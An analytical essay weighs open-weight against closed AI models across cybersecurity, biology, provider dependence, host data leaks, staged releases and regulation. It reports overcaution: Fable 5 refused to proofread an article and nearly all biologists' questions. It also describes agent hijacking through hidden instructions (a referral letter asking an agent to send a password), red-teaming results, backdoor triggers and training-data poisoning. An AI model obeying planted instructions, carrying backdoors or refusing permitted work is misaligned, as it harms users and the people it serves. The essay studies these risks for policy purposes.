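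Attackers have advantages too. They may need only one overlooked flaw to break in, and they can learn where to look from a published fix, as the Firefox case showed. Many devices, such as old routers and hospital machines, rarely get updates. Access to source code may also matter less than it used to, since OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without it.

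Anthropic's experience suggests that most software is closer to the 30-day column than the five-day one, because its partners found flaws faster than anyone could repair them. Models can help by writing and testing repairs, but people still have to install the repairs, and a company that fears breaking a working system may wait for weeks. The restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders four to five months before an open model could write exploits about as well as Mythos Preview could. Without better records, nobody outside the project can say how many of the 10,000 flaws were still unfixed at the end of that period.

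Uren thinks governments should stop trying to keep capable models from criminals and put their effort into strengthening computer systems. Strengthening systems helps under any release policy, because faster repairs improve the outcome in every row of the table. The advice to stop trying to keep models from criminals is less convincing, since a delay of a few months is valuable if people use it to make those repairs.

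### Biology

Amodei fears that attackers would outpace defenders in biology because a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Anthropic's post cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded the rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines, to show how slow defence is even in the best case.

The history of those vaccines supports what he says about defence. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, after large trials, and much of the world waited well into 2021 or longer for a dose. A model that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved a few days out of a year or more. Trials, manufacturing and delivery took the rest, and publishing a model's weights would speed these up only a little.

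The other part of the argument, that an attack could be quick, is less certain. An attacker also has to obtain a dangerous organism, grow it and keep it infectious, and can't test a pandemic virus openly. Written advice doesn't give a beginner the laboratory skills for this work. If most people who attempt these steps fail, a model adds less danger than Amodei fears, and the comparison between a quick attack and a slow defence is misleading. Amodei may still be right about the few people who already have laboratory skills and lack only specific knowledge.

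Defence against a new disease doesn't have to wait for a vaccine. Governments can prepare in advance with good masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection, which work against many diseases, including ones nobody has seen before. They can also arrange for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures would make any release of a capable biology model less dangerous, but hardly any of them require public weights, so they are a reason to worry less about open models rather than a benefit of having them.

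A stronger reply is that openness would let more scientists work on vaccines, treatments and detection, including in countries where developers of closed models don't offer them. Restriction does hinder research, as biologists found when Fable 5 refused almost all of their questions. But most of this research doesn't need detailed help with making viruses more dangerous, and the fairly few people who do need it usually work at institutions that a developer can check. In software, by contrast, almost every organisation has systems to defend. Trusted access is therefore likely to exclude a smaller share of defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, although checking an institution doesn't establish what its research is for, as the chikungunya application showed.

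Equal access would favour defence in biology only if laboratory work still limited attackers who had a model's help, and if defenders had protection already in place or could distribute it within weeks. Defenders don't meet that condition today, and experiments are needed to test whether laboratory work would still limit attackers.

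## Dependence on a few providers or a few base models

Even defenders who qualify for trusted access depend on the company that grants it. The signatories of Nvidia's open letter see this dependence as a drawback of closed models, because a handful of them can become single points of failure, meaning parts that stop a whole system when they break.

Suppose ten hospitals each have a 10% chance of losing their AI system during a year. If they use ten unrelated systems, an average of one hospital a year will lose its system, and the chance that three or more do is about 7%. If all ten use the same system, the average is still one a year, but there is a 10% chance that all ten lose it together, leaving no neighbouring hospital able to take over the work.

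A provider may cut off its customers' access, let somebody steal their data, change its terms, or use its position to decide what customers can do and to read what they write. Open weights help with some of these problems much more than others.

### Losing access

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a US government order to bar foreign nationals from the model. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and the company cut off every customer that day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Access returned on 1 July, after about 19 days. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls the shutdown the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

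Customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer than those who used Anthropic's own service. A company that had signed up with all three clouds in case one failed would have lost access to the model on all three at once, because they offered the same one.

The damage was limited, since Anthropic's other models kept working and few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. An earlier dispute probably disrupted more established work. In February the Pentagon asked for a version of Anthropic's model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Anthropic declined, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products.

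A downloaded model would have kept running through the June suspension, because no supplier could have switched it off. It would not have helped a defence contractor in February, because a government can also forbid its contractors to use a model on their own machines. The June order raised a similar problem, because it covered foreign nationals living in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of people who use their AI tools. A hospital might have to withhold a tool from its foreign nurses.

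### Break-ins and leaks

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, but members of an online forum soon gained access. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group located the model by combining his credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. A source in the group said its members hadn't used the model for hacking. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor, though Fortune (2026) wrote two weeks after the model's announcement that the group still had access. There is no report that the group obtained the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

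Customers have more reason to worry about their own data. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026), chief research officer of the security company Dragos, tested what happens to text sent to AI hosts. Between July and November 2026, his team sent hosts nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, access keys and web addresses. Each secret went to one host in one request, so the team could trace any attempt to use it back to the request that had leaked.

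Attackers copied prompts from at least three hosts. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the attackers stole a couple of hundred keys to Amazon's cloud, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Some data leaked without any break-in. Resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened planted links from more than half of the requests sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention. Some of these requests had gone to American hosts that resold the laboratory's models. Some of the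 links received visits months later, and one turned up in a company's internal chat in China, though a system might have opened others just to answer the question.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, responded by removing three of them. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of its connections, some only as a precaution, until they pass a check.

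These findings cast doubt on the claim that more hosts mean more security. Marketplaces like OpenRouter are a common way to reach open-weight models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a proposal for more American open releases, reports that Chinese laboratories' share of OpenRouter's weekly traffic was over 45% by April 2026. A customer who can choose among dozens of hosts depends less on any one of them, but some of those hosts will protect data badly. Moore recommends that organisations run models on their own machines where they can, and otherwise deal directly with a major provider.

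Intermediaries can also leak data by accident. 302.ai sells access to ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other models through one service, so a company that uses it to avoid relying on one developer relies on 302.ai instead. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that 302.ai left customers' files in publicly accessible storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and birth dates. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had taken the files.

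### Changed terms and control over use

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic says it needs the data to study and stop jailbreaks, and admits the policy has "real costs" for its relations with customers. A hospital that required immediate deletion would have had to drop that rule or go without the model. The conflict is hard to avoid because an intruder or a careless employee could expose the same stored conversations that help a host catch attackers.

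Fable 5 also came back in July with a stricter classifier, and Anthropic planned to charge subscribers separately for the model after the first week. After complaints, it extended their access by a few days. Customers who had signed up in June had to accept the changes or leave.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep using that version for as long as they like, and anyone who rents it from a host can switch to another host of the same model if the price rises. But the developer can still release its next model under a stricter licence or not release it at all, and the old copy becomes less useful as newer models improve.

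A host's rules can also affect work that involves no attack. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) complains that Fable 5 wouldn't proofread his article about that break-in and passed him to a weaker model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees open models as a guard against top-down control that could let governments interfere with access to information.

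Whether such control is harmful depends on who uses it and for what. Anthropic used it when it refused to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance. The Malian intelligence service's surveillance platform uses a local model, so no supplier can refuse this use.

### Shared flaws in open base models

Open models can create single points of failure too. A base model is one that other developers adapt for their own products, usually by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues warn that if many products rest on a few base models, a flaw in one model can make all the products built on it fail in similar ways. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute. That figure covers a family of models and doesn't show how many people use each derivative. Still, ten hospitals could buy from ten software companies without realising that all ten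 products are built on Qwen models.

A fix also has to pass through several organizations before it reaches users. If Alibaba fixed a flaw, each software company would have to obtain the new version, repeat its fine-tuning and check that its product still worked, and then each hospital would have to install the update. A company that had gone out of business or lost interest would leave its customers with the flaw.

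### Hijacked agents

The best-known test of such flaws concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. For example, a hospital's agent might open a referral letter with hidden instructions to send a doctor's password to a stranger. Running the model on the hospital's own machines doesn't prevent this, because the agent still reads the letter.

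In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

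The US government has a stake in this comparison, and its commerce secretary cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself make it easy to hijack. The Manhattan Institute notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same study.

Chinese models also differ from one another. For its July 2026 test of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, CAISI built a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid attacks in all three. It collected 31 public attacks, picked the one that worked best against each model in a trial round, and then used it to try to get the agent to do four malicious tasks. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that kept adapting its attacks to the model, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than the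 other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. The adaptive test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks.

Closed models are vulnerable as well. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. Attacks that beat the stronger models often worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was less likely. So if an organisation uses several models for safety, one attack may still work on more than one of them.

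### Insecure code

The Manhattan Institute reports two other tests that found flaws in code written by Chinese models. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike, which later signed Nvidia's letter in favour of open weights, gave DeepSeek-R1 programming tasks that mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. These mentions made the model up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws, even when they were irrelevant to the task. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The code from one, Qwen3-Coder, had a vulnerability score 130% higher.

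These are relative increases. If a model wrote badly flawed code 20% of the time, a 50% increase would bring that to 30%, so most of its programs would still be free of severe flaws. The pattern doesn't prove sabotage, because training a model to avoid a political subject might also make its work worse whenever the subject comes up. But the flaw is equally dangerous to a hospital that uses the code, whatever caused it.

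### Why hidden behaviour is hard to find

CrowdStrike could find this pattern because it guessed which subjects to try. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger nobody would guess. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take almost 4,000 years. The trigger might also be a date or a type of customer.

Having the weights helps somewhat, because a researcher can look for unusual patterns in the model's internal numbers. But she has to know which patterns would be suspicious, and she can't find a backdoor's trigger by reading the weights, as she might by reading ordinary code.

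A subtle effect is hard to detect even for someone who knows the trigger. To reliably detect an increase from 20% to 30% in the share of programs with flaws, a tester would need about 300 programs written with the trigger and 300 without it. A programmer who looks at a dozen will probably attribute any flaws to ordinary mistakes.

Planting a backdoor may take much less effort. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and UK AISI in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents were enough. It also says there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in any Chinese model. Closed models also learn from huge collections of text, so someone could poison them the same way, and outsiders would have even fewer ways to find out.

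### What a hospital would have to weigh

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records could use a closed model from its developer, rent an open one from another host, or run an open one itself.

| Question | Closed model from its developer | Open model from another host | Open model on the hospital's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees patient data? | The hospital and the developer | The hospital, the host and any reseller | The hospital and its technical contractors |
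| Who repairs the model? | The developer | The host, if it adopts the fix | The hospital or its software supplier |
| Who can cut access? | The developer, or a government through it | The host, though the hospital can switch to another | No supplier, though a government can forbid its use |
| Who can notice an attack? | The developer and the hospital | The host, if it monitors, and the hospital | The hospital |

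A hospital that runs the model itself gets the most privacy but also takes on the most work. It needs suitable hardware and staff who can install patches and read security logs. Criminals who break into its network may disable both the model and the patient records. A large teaching hospital might manage this better than a careless hosting company would, but a small clinic probably couldn't.

A hospital that rents a model can check some of its host's promises by putting fake passwords in its prompts, as Moore did, and treating any use of them as a sign of a leak. This works only for secrets that a thief would try to use, so it would not detect the theft of a diagnosis that the thief only reads.

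Some hospitals may prefer to use a hosted model for daily work and keep a smaller downloaded one in reserve. They would need to test the reserve model on their own tasks in advance and check which base model it comes from, because if it shares a base with the hosted one, both could fail for the same reason.

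## Partial release and the law

A developer can combine controlled access with open weights. It can offer a model through an interface first and publish the weights later, give the weights only to people it has checked, attach conditions to the download, or publish a weaker model and keep its best one private. Governments can regulate any of these choices, though they have more power over some developers than others.

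### Between an interface and a free download

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If the early steps give access only through an interface, the developer keeps every control a host has until it publishes the weights. A stage helps only if something changes before the next one. The developer might learn something that persuades it to stop, or other people might use the time to prepare, for instance by fixing flaws in their software. If the developer will publish the weights on a set date whatever it learns, the stage only gives other people time to prepare.

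Giving weights to vetted researchers lets them study a model's internal workings and test how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning. The developer can check the researchers' identities and make them sign a contract, but it can't see what they do with their copies. In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept sharing copies and building on them.

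The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each of ten research groups has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak is just under 10%. With 100 groups it is about 63%. A developer that wants broad scrutiny therefore has to accept a high risk of losing control of the model. A leak is still less damaging than publication in one respect, because reputable hosting companies won't offer a stolen model.

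A licence lets anyone download the weights on certain conditions. It works best against companies that can be identified and have money to lose, and hardly at all against criminals. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited this. Tse and colleagues add that conditions often disappear when people alter a model and upload it again. Many developers don't impose any. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion parameters, and 29% of American ones, have the very permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences.

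A developer can keep its best model behind an interface and publish an older or smaller one. This gives researchers a former frontier model to examine, and it adds little risk if other open models are already as capable. The Manhattan Institute says that the leading American companies don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Those companies want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The institute proposes that, in return, they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

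| Arrangement | Controls the developer keeps | Benefits of openness | Effect of one leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | All of a host's controls until the weights come out, then none | Few at first, all at the end | Ends the remaining stages at once |
| Weights for vetted researchers | Choice of recipients and legal claims against them | Research on internals and tampering, but no independence for ordinary users | Lets outsiders run the model without any controls |
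| Download under licence | Legal claims against companies it can identify | Nearly all, within the conditions | Changes little, because anyone can already download the model |
| Older or weaker model | All controls over the best model, none over the published one | Research, privacy and independence, with less capability | Changes nothing for the published model, but removes control of the best one if its weights leak |

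Tse and colleagues also mention encrypting the weights so that they run only on chips with an authorised key. A hospital could then keep its patient records in the building, and the developer could still withdraw the model. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model, and the hospital would again depend on a supplier that could switch the model off.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI tried a staged release of GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments while Z.AI tested and strengthened the safeguards. The company also offered to use a GLM model to scan open-source projects for flaws. It admitted that it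 couldn't control how people used or changed GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. His employer later wrote its framework with Z.AI, so he isn't disinterested, but the delay was a departure for a company that usually publishes quickly.

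Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains why the company was concerned. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, it solved 130 tasks with the longer time limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Fable 5 was well ahead on both benchmarks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Fable 5 scored 83.8%. These are Z.AI's own figures, and noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.AI apparently didn't itself run the closed models on ExploitGym.

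GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training. Anyone with enough skill, data and computing power could therefore have tried to achieve the same gains using the weights Z.AI published in June. This weakens the case for publishing older models as a safe compromise, because a developer that tests an old model only in its current form may miss capabilities that others could add through further training.

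Tse and colleagues write that vetted partners got the model first, followed by wider access and the API, and finally the weights. The steps were closer together than this suggests. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported on 15 August that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could already use the model. The partners therefore had exclusive access for a day at most, unless theirs began before the announcement. Subscribers still used the model on Z.AI's terms, and the company could have blocked them.

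Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August according to noze, or on 28 August according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Hugging Face lets developers require users to request access before downloading a model, but the site's record for GLM-5.3 shows that Z.AI left this setting off. By 2 September the site had counted more than 94,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 and more than 441,000 of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that people had been using the smaller version under the name Ox Alpha before Z.AI confirmed what it was.

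Flash has an ordinary MIT licence. The full model's licence is almost the same but adds a condition for companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months. These companies must pass a security review by Z.AI before any commercial use, and Z.AI decides what the review involves. noze points out that the condition doesn't apply to companies that build the model into their own products or only pass requests to another host.

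This condition is an odd security measure because it covers the giant cloud companies, which have the most money and staff for safeguards. A small host that runs no classifier, or a criminal with rented machines, can use the model without a review. The condition may be useful if a review leads a large host to add protections, but it could mainly give Z.AI influence over its biggest hosting competitors.

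It's hard to say what the two weeks achieved. Z.AI said it had trained the model to reject malicious requests while supporting defensive tests, but users with the weights can try to remove that training. The model card for *GLM-5.3* doesn't report what the security partners found or what Z.AI changed in response. Z.AI reported that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in other people's software, over 1,000 of them serious. If software makers take a month to release a fix, as in the earlier example, a two-week delay ends before the fix arrives. In the autumn, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build its attack on Firefox.

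Cornelißen thinks the release helped attackers less than the headlines suggested. The full weights take up 1,508 gigabytes, and even the most compressed version needs 217 and loses much of its quality. He argues that anyone who can afford suitable hardware could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model instead. This is a fair point about cost, but he admits that nobody can block a user who runs the model on their own machine.

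### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

In November 2026, about three months after this release, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework by Tse and colleagues for managing the risks of open-weight models. It applies only to models near the frontier. The team adapted it from a more general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute. That earlier framework assumed that developers could restrict access and monitor use.

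They ask developers to consider four factors. The deployment environment is where the model runs and the rules and oversight it runs under. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, from ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks to groups with as much money and computing power as a developer. The enabling capability is what the model can do that makes a particular kind of harm possible. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, which depends on things like how quickly its companies install security updates and whether its DNA suppliers screen orders.

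The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more danger than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years if defences improve.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Publishing the weights makes the model's environment harder to predict and gives every kind of attacker access at once, including beginners who rely on a copy that others have altered. A developer should therefore judge an open-weight model by what a well-funded group could make it do with further training, and a closed model by what it does in normal use with its safeguards on.

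Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model for a serious attack, and 2% of those with unrestricted access would succeed. If a host's safeguards stop 90% of them, 100 people get the help they want and two succeed. If the developer publishes the weights, 20 succeed. To bring the number back to two, the published model would have to be weak enough that only 0.2% of the attackers succeeded with it.

The gap between the two models depends on how well the safeguards work. If the host stops only 10% of the attackers, 18 succeed with the closed model and 20 with the open one, so there is little reason for different thresholds. Tse and colleagues accept that a higher threshold for a closed model is justified only if the company running it manages it well.

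They then sort models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even if people remove the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and ways to report problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, restrict access to vetted users or offer an API while evaluating the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

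In the yellow zone, the developer of an open-weight model can't rely on a host's controls, so it has to do more before release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining defense is for hosts, download sites and potential victims to protect themselves.

The framework also advises developers to try to produce the most dangerous version of a model before they publish it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training, the tools or the form of release. Tse and colleagues want the most demanding checks, including outside audits, for models that exceed the closed frontier, shared standard tests for those that match it, and lighter checks for those well below it. GLM-5.3 is hard to place on this scale because, by Z.AI's figures, it matched the closed frontier at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them.

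The framework's main weakness is that it gives no way to measure or combine the four factors. Tse and colleagues want an overall judgment instead of a separate test for each factor. That is reasonable when the evidence is so uncertain, but it means two developers could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the advice. A developer with a commercial reason to publish could also assume that society is more resilient than it is.

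Z.AI has such a reason, and three of its employees helped to write the framework. The framework uses GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice without stating which zone the model was in. If it was in the yellow zone on 14 August, unrestricted publication two weeks later was justified only if something had moved it to the green zone. For now, the company is judging its own release, and it could settle the question by publishing the tests it ran on an altered version of the model.

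Other developers have the same problem. *Beyond the Binary* points out that Meta published its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. One company can also publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and there is no common standard for deciding which is right.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, normally requires companies that offer general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for other companies that build on the models. Article 53 exempts a model from this requirement if it has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The developer must still follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

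The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can add models trained with less computation if they are capable enough.

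Engineers estimate the number of calculations used in training as six times the number of parameters active for each token, times the number of training tokens. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token. A model with 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need about 7.2 × 10^24 calculations, just below the threshold, even if it had 750 billion parameters in total. The threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how well a model can hack.

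A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open models after release, so it stresses safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on them. The code also exempts developers from the code's security commitments for any model less capable than one the public can already download. This exemption applies the idea of marginal risk, since the theft of a model matters less if the thief could have downloaded a better one.

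The exemption can depend on a model's licence. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or sets special terms for users above a certain size. GLM-5.3 could therefore lose the exemption because of Z.AI's condition for large hosts. Flash, which has an MIT licence, could qualify unless the Commission decides that it carries systemic risk.

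The Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so in principle it covers weights a Chinese company posts on a public website. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine is a serious threat to a company with European customers but matters less to one with no office or income there. An order to withdraw a model also cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

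People who alter a model mostly fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Other laws still apply to crimes committed with the altered model.

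### The United States government

In October 2023 President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study models with widely available weights. In July 2024 the agency concluded that there wasn't enough evidence either to justify restricting the open models then available or to rule out restricting later ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if a model showed them. Any restriction would then have depended on a model's capability and on the risk its release added.

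President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models but let developers decide how to release their models. *Beyond the Binary*, written just before the plan appeared, found voluntary federal guidelines for managing AI risks but no enforceable rules on publishing weights.

American export law gives developers a reason to publish their weights, because it generally doesn't cover technology that its owner has made freely available to the public. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most heavily trained closed models, even to a single customer, but exempted openly published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

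The exemption makes some sense, since a licence for each recipient is pointless once anyone can download the file. But a rule based on openness can be strictest where the developer has the most control. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 had a similar effect, because the government would have had nobody to send the order to if the weights had been public.

A law against publishing weights might also face a challenge in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection. The government could answer that weights are less like speech, because people use them mainly to make a machine work and can't read them.

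The release of Kimi K3 changed the debate in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported in July 2026 that the administration was considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories it accused of copying American models through distillation. In September, the National Security Agency and other agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling models on an industrial scale, according to the Manhattan Institute. These objections are mostly about where a model comes from and how its developer trained it. Sanctions on those grounds would apply to a harmless Chinese model but not to a dangerous American one.

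The main alternative is testing, which Amodei wants to make mandatory for capable models. Testing an open model can prevent harm only if it happens before the weights are published. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.AI released the model, so the results could warn users and inform policy but could not affect the release. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, because Moonshot first offered the model through an interface. A staged release therefore gives even a foreign government a chance to examine a model before its weights are published, but not the power to stop their publication.

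### American states

California nearly adopted much stricter rules in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor altered versions of it caused catastrophic harm. The bill would also have required them to be able to shut down every copy they controlled. Supporters of open models objected that no developer can take responsibility for what strangers do with its weights, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

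The following year he signed a milder law, SB 53. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a new model and report serious incidents to the state. The law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as a release, so open-weight models are not exempt. But it relies on disclosure and doesn't forbid companies from releasing a dangerous model.

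A model with 40 billion active parameters would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach California's compute threshold. Many open models, including capable ones, will therefore stay below it, and some of their developers earn too little for the law's main duties to apply. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports from large developers. These laws may not last in their present form, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

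### China

Chinese policy has favoured open models. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China. The article argues that the emphasis on open weights has suited both Beijing and the country's AI industry so far, but that limits may now be necessary.

China's main rules for generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China, whether they use open or closed models. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the rules deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with tests for unexpected capabilities. They don't cover a company that only develops a model and offers no service to the Chinese public, so they have little bearing on publishing weights for use abroad.

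More recent guidance from TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, addresses open models directly. It recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify forbidden uses, according to Tse and colleagues. These recommendations share the weakness of a licence, because the people most likely to cause harm are the least likely to follow them.

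### Weights published abroad

None of these rules makes publication depend on passing a test of dangerous capability. The EU comes closest, since it requires developers to reduce systemic risks and lets the Commission order a model off the market. The table compares the rules that have directly concerned weights.

| Rule | What triggers it | Effect of openness | Power over weights published abroad |
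|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model on the EU market, with more duties for systemic risk | Less documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk | Covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU, but can't recall copies |
| US export rule of January 2025, since abandoned | Sending the weights of heavily trained models abroad | Complete exemption | None |
| California's SB 53 | Training computation, with most duties depending on revenue | None | In practice, only over large developers with business in California |
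| China's rules of 2023 | A service for the public in mainland China | None | Covers Chinese services that use the weights, but not use elsewhere |

A government has the most power over a developer in its own country before the weights are released. China, but not the United States, could have stopped Z.AI from publishing GLM-5.3. After release, a foreign government can act only against people and companies under its jurisdiction. Washington could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove a model's page. It could also forbid cloud companies from hosting the model and contractors from using it.

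Such orders would have some effect, because most people access the largest models through a host. Tse and colleagues regard download sites and hosting companies as the main places left for identity checks and monitoring once a developer has published its weights. But ModelScope, a Chinese site, also distributes open models, and anyone who already has a copy can share it directly. A national ban would therefore mostly stop law-abiding companies, including defenders who need a model they can run themselves.
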